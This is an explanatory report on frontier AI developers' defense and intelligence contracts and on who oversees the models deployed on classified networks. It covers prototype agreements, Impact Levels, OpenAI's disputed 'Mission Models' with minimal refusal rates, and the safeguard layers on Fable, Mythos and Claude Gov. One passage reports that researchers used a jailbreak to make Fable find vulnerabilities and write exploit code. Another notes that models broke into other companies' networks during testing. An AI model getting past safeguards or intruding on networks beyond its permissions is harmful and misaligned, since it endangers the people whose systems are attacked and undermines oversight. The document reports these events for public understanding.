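# Frontier AI companies' defense and intelligence contracts and the oversight of the models built under them

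## How a commercial AI model comes to be used on classified networks

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell them to the public, businesses and, increasingly, governments. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to prototype AI tools for military work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO 2025). The companies' models now run on military networks, including some classified ones.

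Companies often supply the military with a different version of a product than the public gets. That version may have different terms, different safeguards or a differently trained underlying model. Civilian regulators, the company's own safety staff and the national-security agencies could each claim to oversee it. Which of them does so depends a good deal on how the company made the model and where it runs.

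### From training to installation

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Billions of numbers inside the function, called weights, determine those probabilities. The weights start out random, and the developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through it. After each batch, an algorithm measures how far the predictions missed the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

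After this process, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. The developer therefore fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights again, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. Fine-tuning can also adapt a finished commercial model to a single customer. Anthropic offers US national security customers a set of models called Claude Gov, which it says refuse less when handling classified material and better understand intelligence documents and certain languages and dialects. Anthropic described these changes without explaining how it made them, and said the models went through the same safety testing as its other models.

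Many of the controls on a commercial chatbot's behavior are outside the model's weights. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message, sets its role. Logs let the company's staff notice misuse and close accounts. Together, these controls make up the safety stack. The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04, on federal purchases of language models, has a similar list, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*: "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". Fine-tuning differs from the other items because it produces a different set of model files, whereas a company can switch off a filter without changing the model.

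Installing a model on a classified network means copying its weights into a data center that the government has approved for classified data and setting up whichever parts of the safety stack will go with them. Amazon and Microsoft rent out cloud computing that meets the Pentagon's security standards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds a reusable Pentagon authorization, which shortens the approval work for each new military system. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the company's cloud for secret data, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to the military's secret network and a staff of cleared US citizens.

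Software firms add the layer that users see, so a soldier can use a model without an account with the company that trained it. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and operational data for military staff. Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* reports that Anthropic joined with Palantir and AWS in November 2024 to supply its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies. The military came to use Claude mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the model sat on top of existing software, was available only in certain parts of a classified environment and had no connection to anything that could issue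 a weapon command. In 2025, CDAO listed other routes, including the Pentagon's data platform, Advana, and an Army workspace powered by a product called Ask Sage.

The Pentagon can also replace the model. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it moved Maven to other companies' models. In September 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

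The lawsuits that followed addressed how much control the developer keeps over a model after installation. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that a federal judge in California found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. In a parallel case in Washington, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once deployed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court there thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. On either account, the developer mainly controls what it trains and sends, and neither court found that it could access and change a running model afterwards. The developer may still have staff on site, however, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*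 (2026) describes an amendment to OpenAI's agreement under which company engineers work inside the military to help it install and use the system.

### Classification, clearances and Impact Levels

Officials classify information when its disclosure would damage national security. The three levels are confidential, secret and top secret, with top secret reserved for information whose disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance and a job that requires access to it. The government grants clearances after investigating people's backgrounds, and those who pass are called "cleared personnel".

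The Pentagon grades cloud services separately, by Impact Level. Each level reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if it were leaked, corrupted or lost. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, sets out four levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Impact Level | Information | Hosting | Provider's staff |
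|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Ordinary commercial cloud, over the internet | Basic background check, no citizenship rule |
| 4 | Unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to control | Cloud mainly for government bodies and their contractors | Moderate check, US persons |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As at level 4, with stricter controls | Deeper check for staff with access to customer data |
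| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Dedicated infrastructure, reached through the military's secret network, SIPRNet | US citizens with at least a secret clearance |

The Pentagon also uses a level 7. In May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies for "Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7" networks, according to Noury, a Military Times reporter. DISA's guide does not define level 7 because it stops at the secret level and leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies.

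Most of the Pentagon's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors will use these models at level 5. GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Grok is xAI's model, but its supplier is listed as Starshield AI on the portal and as SpaceX in the May 2026 agreements. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil was approved after months of security testing.

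Impact Levels grade information and the systems that hold it. Approval at level 5 shows that a service can protect sensitive data, but it is little evidence of how often the model errs or whether it could help someone build a weapon. The approval applies to a single service rather than to the company that provides it, and DISA requires separate approval for a software product that runs on another firm's approved cloud.

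For level 6, a cloud provider needs cleared facilities and cleared staff, up to its top management, or must show that it can get them. At least five employees must have passed the most thorough background investigation so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. A frontier developer's safety researchers also need clearances to read a model's output on a secret network, even if they know the model well.

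Federal law defines a national security system as one that an agency uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions, and the table shows that such a system can be entirely unclassified. M-26-04's exemption for national security systems can therefore cover unclassified systems, though it encourages agencies to follow its guidance for exempt systems where practicable.

### Who might oversee the model, and what a rule attaches to

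The civilian authorities include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, state attorneys general and, abroad, the European Union's regulators. They rely mostly on companies' duties to disclose training, testing or incidents.

The company oversees itself through a safety framework, which is its published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, and through a usage policy and contract terms that limit what customers may do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. This is a serious objection, but an independent assessor on a classified network would need a clearance and the customer's consent, and the developer at least knows the model.

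The Pentagon's offices and the intelligence agencies, along with their lawyers and inspectors general, oversee what they buy. Their oversight is expanding beyond their own purchases. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up voluntary testing of models under the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

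Who has authority over a model depends on what the rule applies to. A rule may apply to the developer as a company, the training run, the model, the system built on the model, or how people use that system. Much confusion about military AI comes from treating these as the same thing.

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency wants a frontier developer's large commercial model to translate intercepted messages in a rare dialect without refusing when they discuss explosives. The developer's engineers who hold security clearances fine-tune a copy on the agency's files, using one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train the original. Amazon hosts the copy at Impact Level 6, and analysts reach it through Palantir's software.

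If a state requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents, the state's attorney general can enforce that rule against the company regardless of who its customers are. But he may learn little about an agency's copy of the model, since he probably has no clearance and the company may not discuss classified work with him.

Suppose a federal rule required a report to the Commerce Department on every training run above a certain amount of computation. The department would learn about the original model's training. But unless the rule added the computation used in fine-tuning to that of the original run, the fine-tuning would fall far below any threshold set to catch frontier models, and the department might never learn about the fine-tuned copy.

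If the rule applies to the model, the fine-tuned copy needs fresh tests only if it counts as a new model. Companies commonly write their safety frameworks this way, with tests for each significant new model. The company's own safety staff would decide whether the copy needs fresh tests, and only those with security clearances could run tests that involve the agency's data.

The system consists of the copy of the model, the safety stack, Amazon's servers and Palantir's interface. Before analysts can log in, a designated agency official must accept the security risk and authorize the system to operate. Because analysts use it for intelligence, it is a national security system and is exempt from some civilian rules.

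Rules on use apply however the model reached the classified network. A law that forbids an agency to search Americans' messages without authority applies whether or not the agency uses a model, and the agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees would investigate a breach. The developer can also write limits on use into its contract, but it may not see the questions analysts ask or the answers they get, which would make violations hard to detect.

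A dispute over how a model may be used can also become a legal dispute over how it was designed. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with contract limits on use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court in Washington then held that Anthropic had manipulated the design and operation of its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

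### Chronology

- June 2025: The Pentagon signs a prototype agreement with OpenAI.
- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI and the Pentagon amend their agreement to cover classified networks.
- 3 March 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with seven companies for classified networks, without Anthropic.
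- 27 August 2026: A federal court in California sets aside one of two designations of Anthropic.
- 25 September 2026: The appeals court in Washington upholds the other.
- 18 November 2026: The government asks the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

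## What the Pentagon agreements of 2025 and 2026 ask the companies to do

The four contracts that the Pentagon signed in mid-2025 are prototype agreements, which leave most of the terms to negotiation. The public knew little about those terms until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents describe close cooperation between the companies and the military but are less clear about whether the Pentagon paid anyone to retrain a model, partly because the government blacked out the passages most likely to answer this.

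### The prototype agreement as a legal form

Federal agencies normally buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how they run a competition, what accounts the seller keeps and which standard clauses the contract contains. Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon avoid most of these rules for a prototype project by entering into an "other transaction". Congress defined the term only as something other than a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. The project must be directly relevant to making military personnel more effective or to improving equipment that the armed forces use or plan to acquire.

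Under the statute, a "prototype" can be a pilot project or a new application of commercial technology for defense purposes, as well as something newly built. A company could therefore deliver a prototype by connecting its ordinary commercial model to a military logistics database, without training the model further.

Congress wanted this form of agreement to attract companies that do not usually work for the military. A project typically qualifies because a "nontraditional defense contractor" participates significantly, meaning a company that has not done Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's agreement as having such a participant and as exempt from those standards.

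This exemption can limit what the government learns about a company's costs. Large procurement contracts often require the seller to disclose its costs, which would show how much it spent on computing for a customer's model. Under a fixed-amount prototype agreement like OpenAI's, the Pentagon pays for agreed results and may never learn that figure. Section 4022, as it stood in 2025, still required a senior procurement official to approve in writing any prototype project expected to cost more than $100 million. Agreements providing for more than $5 million in payments also generally had to let the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examine the participants' records.

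The public sees even less. The journalist Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that prototype agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the best-known public site for federal awards, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. For years anyone could find them in another federal database without an account, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting that database's visitors to a site that requires one. Poulson also reported that a security researcher had inserted two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into the official records, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single entry.

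Ordinary defense contracts also contain standard clauses on data rights, which set out what the government may do with the software and technical information it receives. The government generally gets broad rights to what it paid to develop and narrow rights to what the company developed with its own money. In a prototype agreement, the two sides can negotiate these rights from scratch. For a language model, they would need to decide whether the Pentagon may keep a fine-tuned copy after the agreement ends, give it to another contractor or train it further, and whether the developer may use military data to train its next commercial model.

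Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes guidance that the Pentagon issued in August 2025 on obtaining the rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life cycles. To upgrade a model without its developer's help, the Pentagon would need both the weights and permission to change them. The Pentagon issued the guidance after making all four awards, and The Intercept's reporting does not describe the agreements' terms on this point.

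Section 4022 also lets the Pentagon move from a prototype to full production without another competition, as long as it chose the participants competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. Notices for such projects often mention this in advance. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told bidders for AI tools to track space and missile threats that a successful prototype could lead directly to a production contract (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats*, 2026). HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competed, so OpenAI appears to meet the first condition. A prototype worth a few million dollars can make a company and its tested model the obvious choice for a far larger contract.

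### The $200 million ceiling and the money committed

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, which is the most it could eventually cost. When it made the award, the Pentagon made a binding commitment to pay only $1,999,998, about 1 percent of that limit, from its research and testing budget. HigherGov's listing, last updated in March 2026, shows only one change to the money since the award, an increase of $1. The Pentagon also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

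Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the four companies were to compete for task orders, which are orders for particular pieces of work. The ceiling is therefore better understood as a limit on future orders than as a budget. Officials said little about what they might order. DefenseScoop noted that the June announcement gave no details of the capabilities or missions involved, and reported after the July awards that CDAO was not being fully transparent.

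Training a frontier model from scratch costs at least tens of millions of dollars in computing, so $2 million cannot have paid for one. It could have paid for fine-tuning an existing model. The computing for a modest fine-tuning run may cost only thousands of dollars, and the engineers who prepare the examples and test the results cost much more. The money could also have gone entirely to software access, briefings and exercises.

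A small payment also doesn't rule out a specially trained model, because a company can pay for the training itself in the hope of later sales. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, a month before it received its own award. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show how much the Pentagon committed to Anthropic, Google or xAI.

### What all four companies agreed to do

The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. But much of the work The Intercept describes consists of people exchanging information.

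Under all four agreements, each company gives the Pentagon access to its best language models and advises it on how to adopt them. The companies also brief officials on how their models perform, how customers use them and how the technology is likely to develop. Google also agreed to brief officials, in classified and unclassified meetings, on how US adversaries use AI, and to run seminars on responsible use. In return, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets for military uses.

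A benchmark dataset is a collection of test questions with known answers or some other way to score responses. Running a model on one does not change the model's weights, but the same material can also be used for training. If the Pentagon gives a company 5,000 intelligence reports with expert summaries, engineers can compare the model's summaries with the experts', or they can fine-tune the model to write more like the experts. If they test the model on the same reports they trained it on, the scores are not a valid measure of its ability, because the answers were in its training data. The contract language that The Intercept quotes allows companies to receive the datasets but does not specify whether they may use them for testing, training or both.

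The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. All four agreements contain this phrase, which is the closest their reported common language comes to describing training, but it doesn't specify how the models would be refined. If tests showed that a model kept misreading the abbreviations in intelligence reports, the company could add a glossary to the system prompt, connect the model to a reference database or fine-tune it on corrected examples. An engineer could reasonably call any of these refinement, but only fine-tuning changes the weights. The company might also fix the problem in its next commercial model, so the Pentagon's feedback would change the product its other customers use.

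Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, pointed to the reference to autonomous systems. She told The Intercept that the companies kept talking about firm limits on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build autonomous systems. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because "autonomous systems" also covers supply drones and software that defends a network without waiting for instructions. Her broader observation that these documents seem to be the first to spell out the extent of the collaboration is hard to dispute.

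The companies also agreed to forecast risks. Their staff hold "threat ideation" exercises, in which participants try to imagine how future models could cause harm, and join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real-world scenarios. The reason given in the contracts is that frontier developers know better than anyone what the next models will be able to do and can help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise.

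This gives a national-security body early warning of risks that civilian regulators might hear about later or not at all, but the warnings come from the companies selling the models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the companies' forecasts so far are light on evidence and tend to emphasize risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether the companies are fit for the task, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their own models broke into other companies' networks during testing. The Intercept's account doesn't mention any duty to tell the Pentagon when a company changes a model's weights. That disclosure would be more useful than a general forecast to anyone overseeing a particular system.

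Later versions of the agreements added more deliverables (things the company must hand over or do), but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 is the only document in the release that covers classified networks. It allows the engineers OpenAI places with the military to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field, and with forces in a theater of operations. The engineers could learn how well the model works there and would be well placed to suggest changes.

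The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released the other companies' agreements for classified networks, where a similar section would most likely appear.

### The dispute over OpenAI's "Mission Models"

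OpenAI's agreement includes a requirement more specific than anything in the language common to the companies' agreements. Version P00003 requires the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), that version defines Mission Models as OpenAI models that are for national security uses and have "minimal refusal rates".

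A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines. The rate depends heavily on the requests. A model might decline almost no routine translation tasks but almost every question about making nerve agents. P00003 gives no number for "minimal", and the released documents do not describe the requests that the Pentagon had in mind.

OpenAI could lower the model's refusal rate without changing its weights, by telling it in a system prompt that its users are authorized officials or by switching off classifiers. If the model still refused because of its training, OpenAI would have to fine-tune it to undo part of that training.

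Khlaaf said the phrase likely meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model changed only to stop refusing harmless requests just for mentioning weapons or violence, as commercial models sometimes do. An analyst who needs a summary of a captured bomb-making manual cannot use a model that refuses such requests. Anthropic advertises a similar change in Claude Gov. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov still refused some requests and ran with external classifiers, though he relied partly on private sources and had not seen the contract. The definition in P00003 makes no exceptions, so it could cover either kind of model.

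OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document makes these denials hard to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed agreements, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether P00003 was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

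A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure exactly what it was. He promised a full account of the error but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the government would share the correct one, but gave no date. There is no sign that the government has done so.

A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. The document does not show which text OpenAI accepted, since the two sides may have used the same number for successive drafts. If so, Evans is right and the Pentagon released the wrong file. But the Pentagon's denial is narrower than his, because a version that a later amendment had replaced would also no longer be active. The Intercept disclosed in its reporting that it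 has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the lawsuit has no bearing on the government lawyer's change of position.

Evans concedes that the Pentagon proposed the language, so both sides' statements are consistent with the military having asked for a model that rarely refuses. OpenAI was interested in special models too. It was already offering custom national-security models to government buyers when it won the June 2025 award, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government*.

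The task also remained after the disputed draft. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on testing, evaluating and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it, including any definition.

### The agreements for classified networks

OpenAI completed its amendment just after Anthropic had refused to sign a similar one without explicit limits on use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the company revised it in March. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the Pentagon also planned a working group of frontier developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities and privacy. These discussions could help officials understand the models, but they would not count as an inspection.

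On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection to use AI on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle as an eighth company. The announcement described the purpose as "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording that Anthropic had rejected.

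The expansion may have been smaller than the announcement made it look. OpenAI confirmed that its part was the deal it had already made, according to an Associated Press report relayed in LB.ua's *Пентагон уклав угоди із сімома технокомпаніями для використання їхнього ШІ* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified networks for years, and it was unclear whether the agreements changed much for them. It was also unclear which products the contracts covered (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

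An unnamed source told the Associated Press that one agreement requires human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. This requirement concerns how the military uses a system, so it would apply equally to a commercial model and to one a company had retrained for combat planning. It would not require anyone to test either model.

The companies also supply different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle provide much of the computing that runs other companies' models. Nvidia mainly supplies its Nemotron models, which are open, meaning that anyone may download and change the weights. This makes them useful for tailoring to defense work, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

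Open models change who can do the fine-tuning. With a closed model like ChatGPT or Claude, the developer holds the weights and would normally have to do any further training or provide a tool for it, so its safety staff have at least a chance to find out. But the Pentagon or one of its contractors could fine-tune a copy of Nemotron on a secret network without telling Nvidia. None of the reports on the May agreements shows that anyone has done so.

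Reflection also works on open models but had not released one when the Pentagon announced the agreement. Its spokeswoman spoke of a "shared understanding" and a "first step". For Reflection at least, the announcement may have been more a statement of intent to work together than a purchase.

### Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies

In October 2025, OpenAI signed another prototype agreement with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million over one year, all obligated at the start. That is 75 percent more than the Pentagon had committed under the far better-known $200 million agreement. Poulson described it in 2026 as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government and found that almost nobody had noticed it.

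The listing describes the work only as "AI platform training" and does not specify who or what OpenAI was to train. OpenAI was most likely teaching Cyber Command's staff to use its products, rather than training a military model. The agreement is classified under U012, the federal code for information technology training, which falls within the category for education and training services. The wording also fits, since people speak of training a model or training users on a platform, but seldom of training a platform. Some doubt remains, because a prototype agreement is an odd way to buy a course and contracting officers do not always choose codes carefully.

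Poulson pointed out that this agreement was in force on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. The agreement is compatible with that statement because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency. However, Cyber Command and the NSA are closely linked, and Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, previously led both at the same time.

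SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Altman had said intelligence agencies could use OpenAI's models only after "a follow-on modification" to the contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon could therefore change this exclusion between themselves, in an amendment that the public never sees.

Anthropic has been more open to intelligence work. Besides its 2024 arrangement with Palantir and Amazon, it has worked with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, according to Poulson, citing his own earlier reporting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Intelligence agencies keep many of their contracts secret, so public databases don't reliably show how many such deals exist or what work they involve.

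### What the documents establish about changes to weights

The Mission Models heading in OpenAI's February amendment is the strongest documentary evidence of work on a separate military model, because the amendment obliges OpenAI to refine something that has a separate name. Refining Mission Models would probably involve fine-tuning if they are copies with their own weights, but OpenAI could do all the work without training if they are the commercial weights with a different system prompt and fewer filters.

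For unclassified use, OpenAI at first offered the military the same ChatGPT that other users get, with the standard guardrails, while Google and xAI agreed to remove some "model-level restrictions", according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. This is the clearest sign that Google and xAI changed how their models behave for the Pentagon, but removing such restrictions could mean either retraining the models or editing their instructions.

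Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps its users' data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. So soldiers' everyday conversations on the service should not end up in the public product. But the commitment applies to one unclassified service and does not cover what a company may do with a benchmark dataset that the Pentagon deliberately hands over, or with material on a classified network.

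The Pentagon has made it easier to find data for such work and to reuse the results. Its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 told the military departments to give CDAO catalogues of their data within 30 days, according to a summary on LexBlog. CDAO must also make models from the strategy's leading projects available to other projects in the department. If a company fine-tuned a model for one of those leading projects and the agreement's data rights allowed reuse, other commands might soon use the model for work its testers had not considered.

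The Intercept quotes no passage that mentions a training run, an amount of computation or the delivery of new weights. This absence counts for less because the government redacted the lists of deliverables, where such items belong. OpenAI's figures make it very unlikely that the Pentagon paid the company to train a model from scratch under the CDAO agreement. Fine-tuning remains entirely possible for all four companies. The first places to look for evidence of it would be the corrected version of P00003 and the classified-network agreements for Google and xAI.

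## When a government version counts as a different model

Companies describe their government products as "custom", "tailored" or "military" versions, and each word can mean anything from a new data center to months of training. Overseers need to know what changed, because earlier safety tests remain valid after some changes but not others. The known cases involve five kinds of change, and a single product can combine several.

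### The five kinds of change

| Kind of change | What the company does | Capabilities | Refusals | Earlier safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New hosting only | Runs the same weights and safeguards in a government-approved data center | Same in principle, though missing tools can limit users | Same | Tests of the model hold |
| 2. Changed safeguards | Keeps the weights but alters the filters, monitors or system prompt | Same in the weights, but users can reach more or less of them | Change with the filters and prompt | Tests of the unfiltered model hold, and tests of the filtered product lapse |
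| 3. Fine-tuned behavior | Trains an existing model further, on its own or public examples, to respond differently | Mostly the same, with some gains and losses | Can change a great deal, even on topics outside the examples | Refusal tests lapse, and capability tests need checking |
| 4. Training on government data | Trains an existing model further on material the government supplies | New knowledge and skill in the customer's field | Can change as a side effect | As for fine-tuned behavior, with new tests for leaks of the data |
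| 5. Trained for government from the start | Builds new weights for a government customer | Unknown until someone tests them | Depend entirely on the new training | None apply |

New hosting and changed safeguards do not change a model's weights. An auditor could confirm this by checking that short digital fingerprints of the commercial and government files match. However, companies sometimes round a model's weights so that it fits on fewer or older chips. Rounding involves no training and usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but the fingerprints would no longer match, and a careful tester would repeat some of the tests.

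Hosting alone can still change how much people get done. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of connections to email and other software, not to its models.

Fine-tuned behavior and training on government data both change a model's weights, but they differ in where the training examples come from. If a model misreads an agency's report format, the company could train it on practice reports written by its own engineers, which would count as fine-tuned behavior, or on real reports from the agency, which would count as training on government data. A model can memorize passages it was trained on and repeat them later, so weights trained on secret reports might need to be protected as secret too, which would limit who could test the model.

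Engineers often store the result of fine-tuning as a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the computer combines with the original weights when the model runs. An adapter counts as fine-tuning because the combined model behaves differently from the original, even though the company could truthfully say it had not changed the original weights.

How well earlier test results apply to a government version depends on what the tests measured. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find a flaw in software and write the code to exploit it. Developers often run them on a version trained not to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Those results remain useful for a government version that refuses less, which is the best argument for treating a lightly fine-tuned model as already tested. But that argument holds only if the fine-tuning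 added no dangerous capabilities that the tested version lacked, and outsiders can't check that when the training data is classified. Refusal test results become outdated more easily, since almost any change to the weights or the system prompt can alter them.

### Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's civilian products are the clearest example of changed safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and supplies Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, to a limited set of organizations. Anthropic pairs the current versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way.

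Fable's safeguards sort requests into safe and unsafe before they reach the main model, as CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic's latest Claude AI model* explains. If a classifier flags a request, a less powerful model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A Fable user who asks for help breaking into a network therefore gets a weaker answer or a refusal, even though the main model's weights could do more.

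Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit them. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

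Anthropic's account of the fix does not mention retraining the main model. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before launch. Their work tested Fable's filters, so it reveals almost nothing about how Mythos behaves for a customer who uses it without them.

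In September 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that Fable 5.1 was available on the company's Claude for Government platform and that Mythos and Opus would be available on classified networks (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*). An intelligence agency using Mythos without further changes would have the same weights as a member of the public using Fable, but could use far more of the model's hacking ability. A government version can therefore count as the same model and still be much riskier than the public one.

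### Claude Gov

Claude Gov differs from standard Claude in its weights as well as its safeguards. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement did not explain how the company had made these models, but its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" that is also less prone to refuse requests involving military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic was trying to show the court how much it had done for the military, but it had no obvious reason to misdescribe the engineering.

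It's less clear whether Anthropic trained Claude Gov on government data. Anthropic said it built the models on "direct feedback" from government customers. To improve the models' grasp of a rare dialect, for example, Anthropic could have trained them on intercepted conversations supplied by an agency. It could also have used purchased recordings and declassified reports, and asked the agency only to judge the results. Anthropic's disclosures are consistent with either possibility.

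The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard is a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block a request or change an answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

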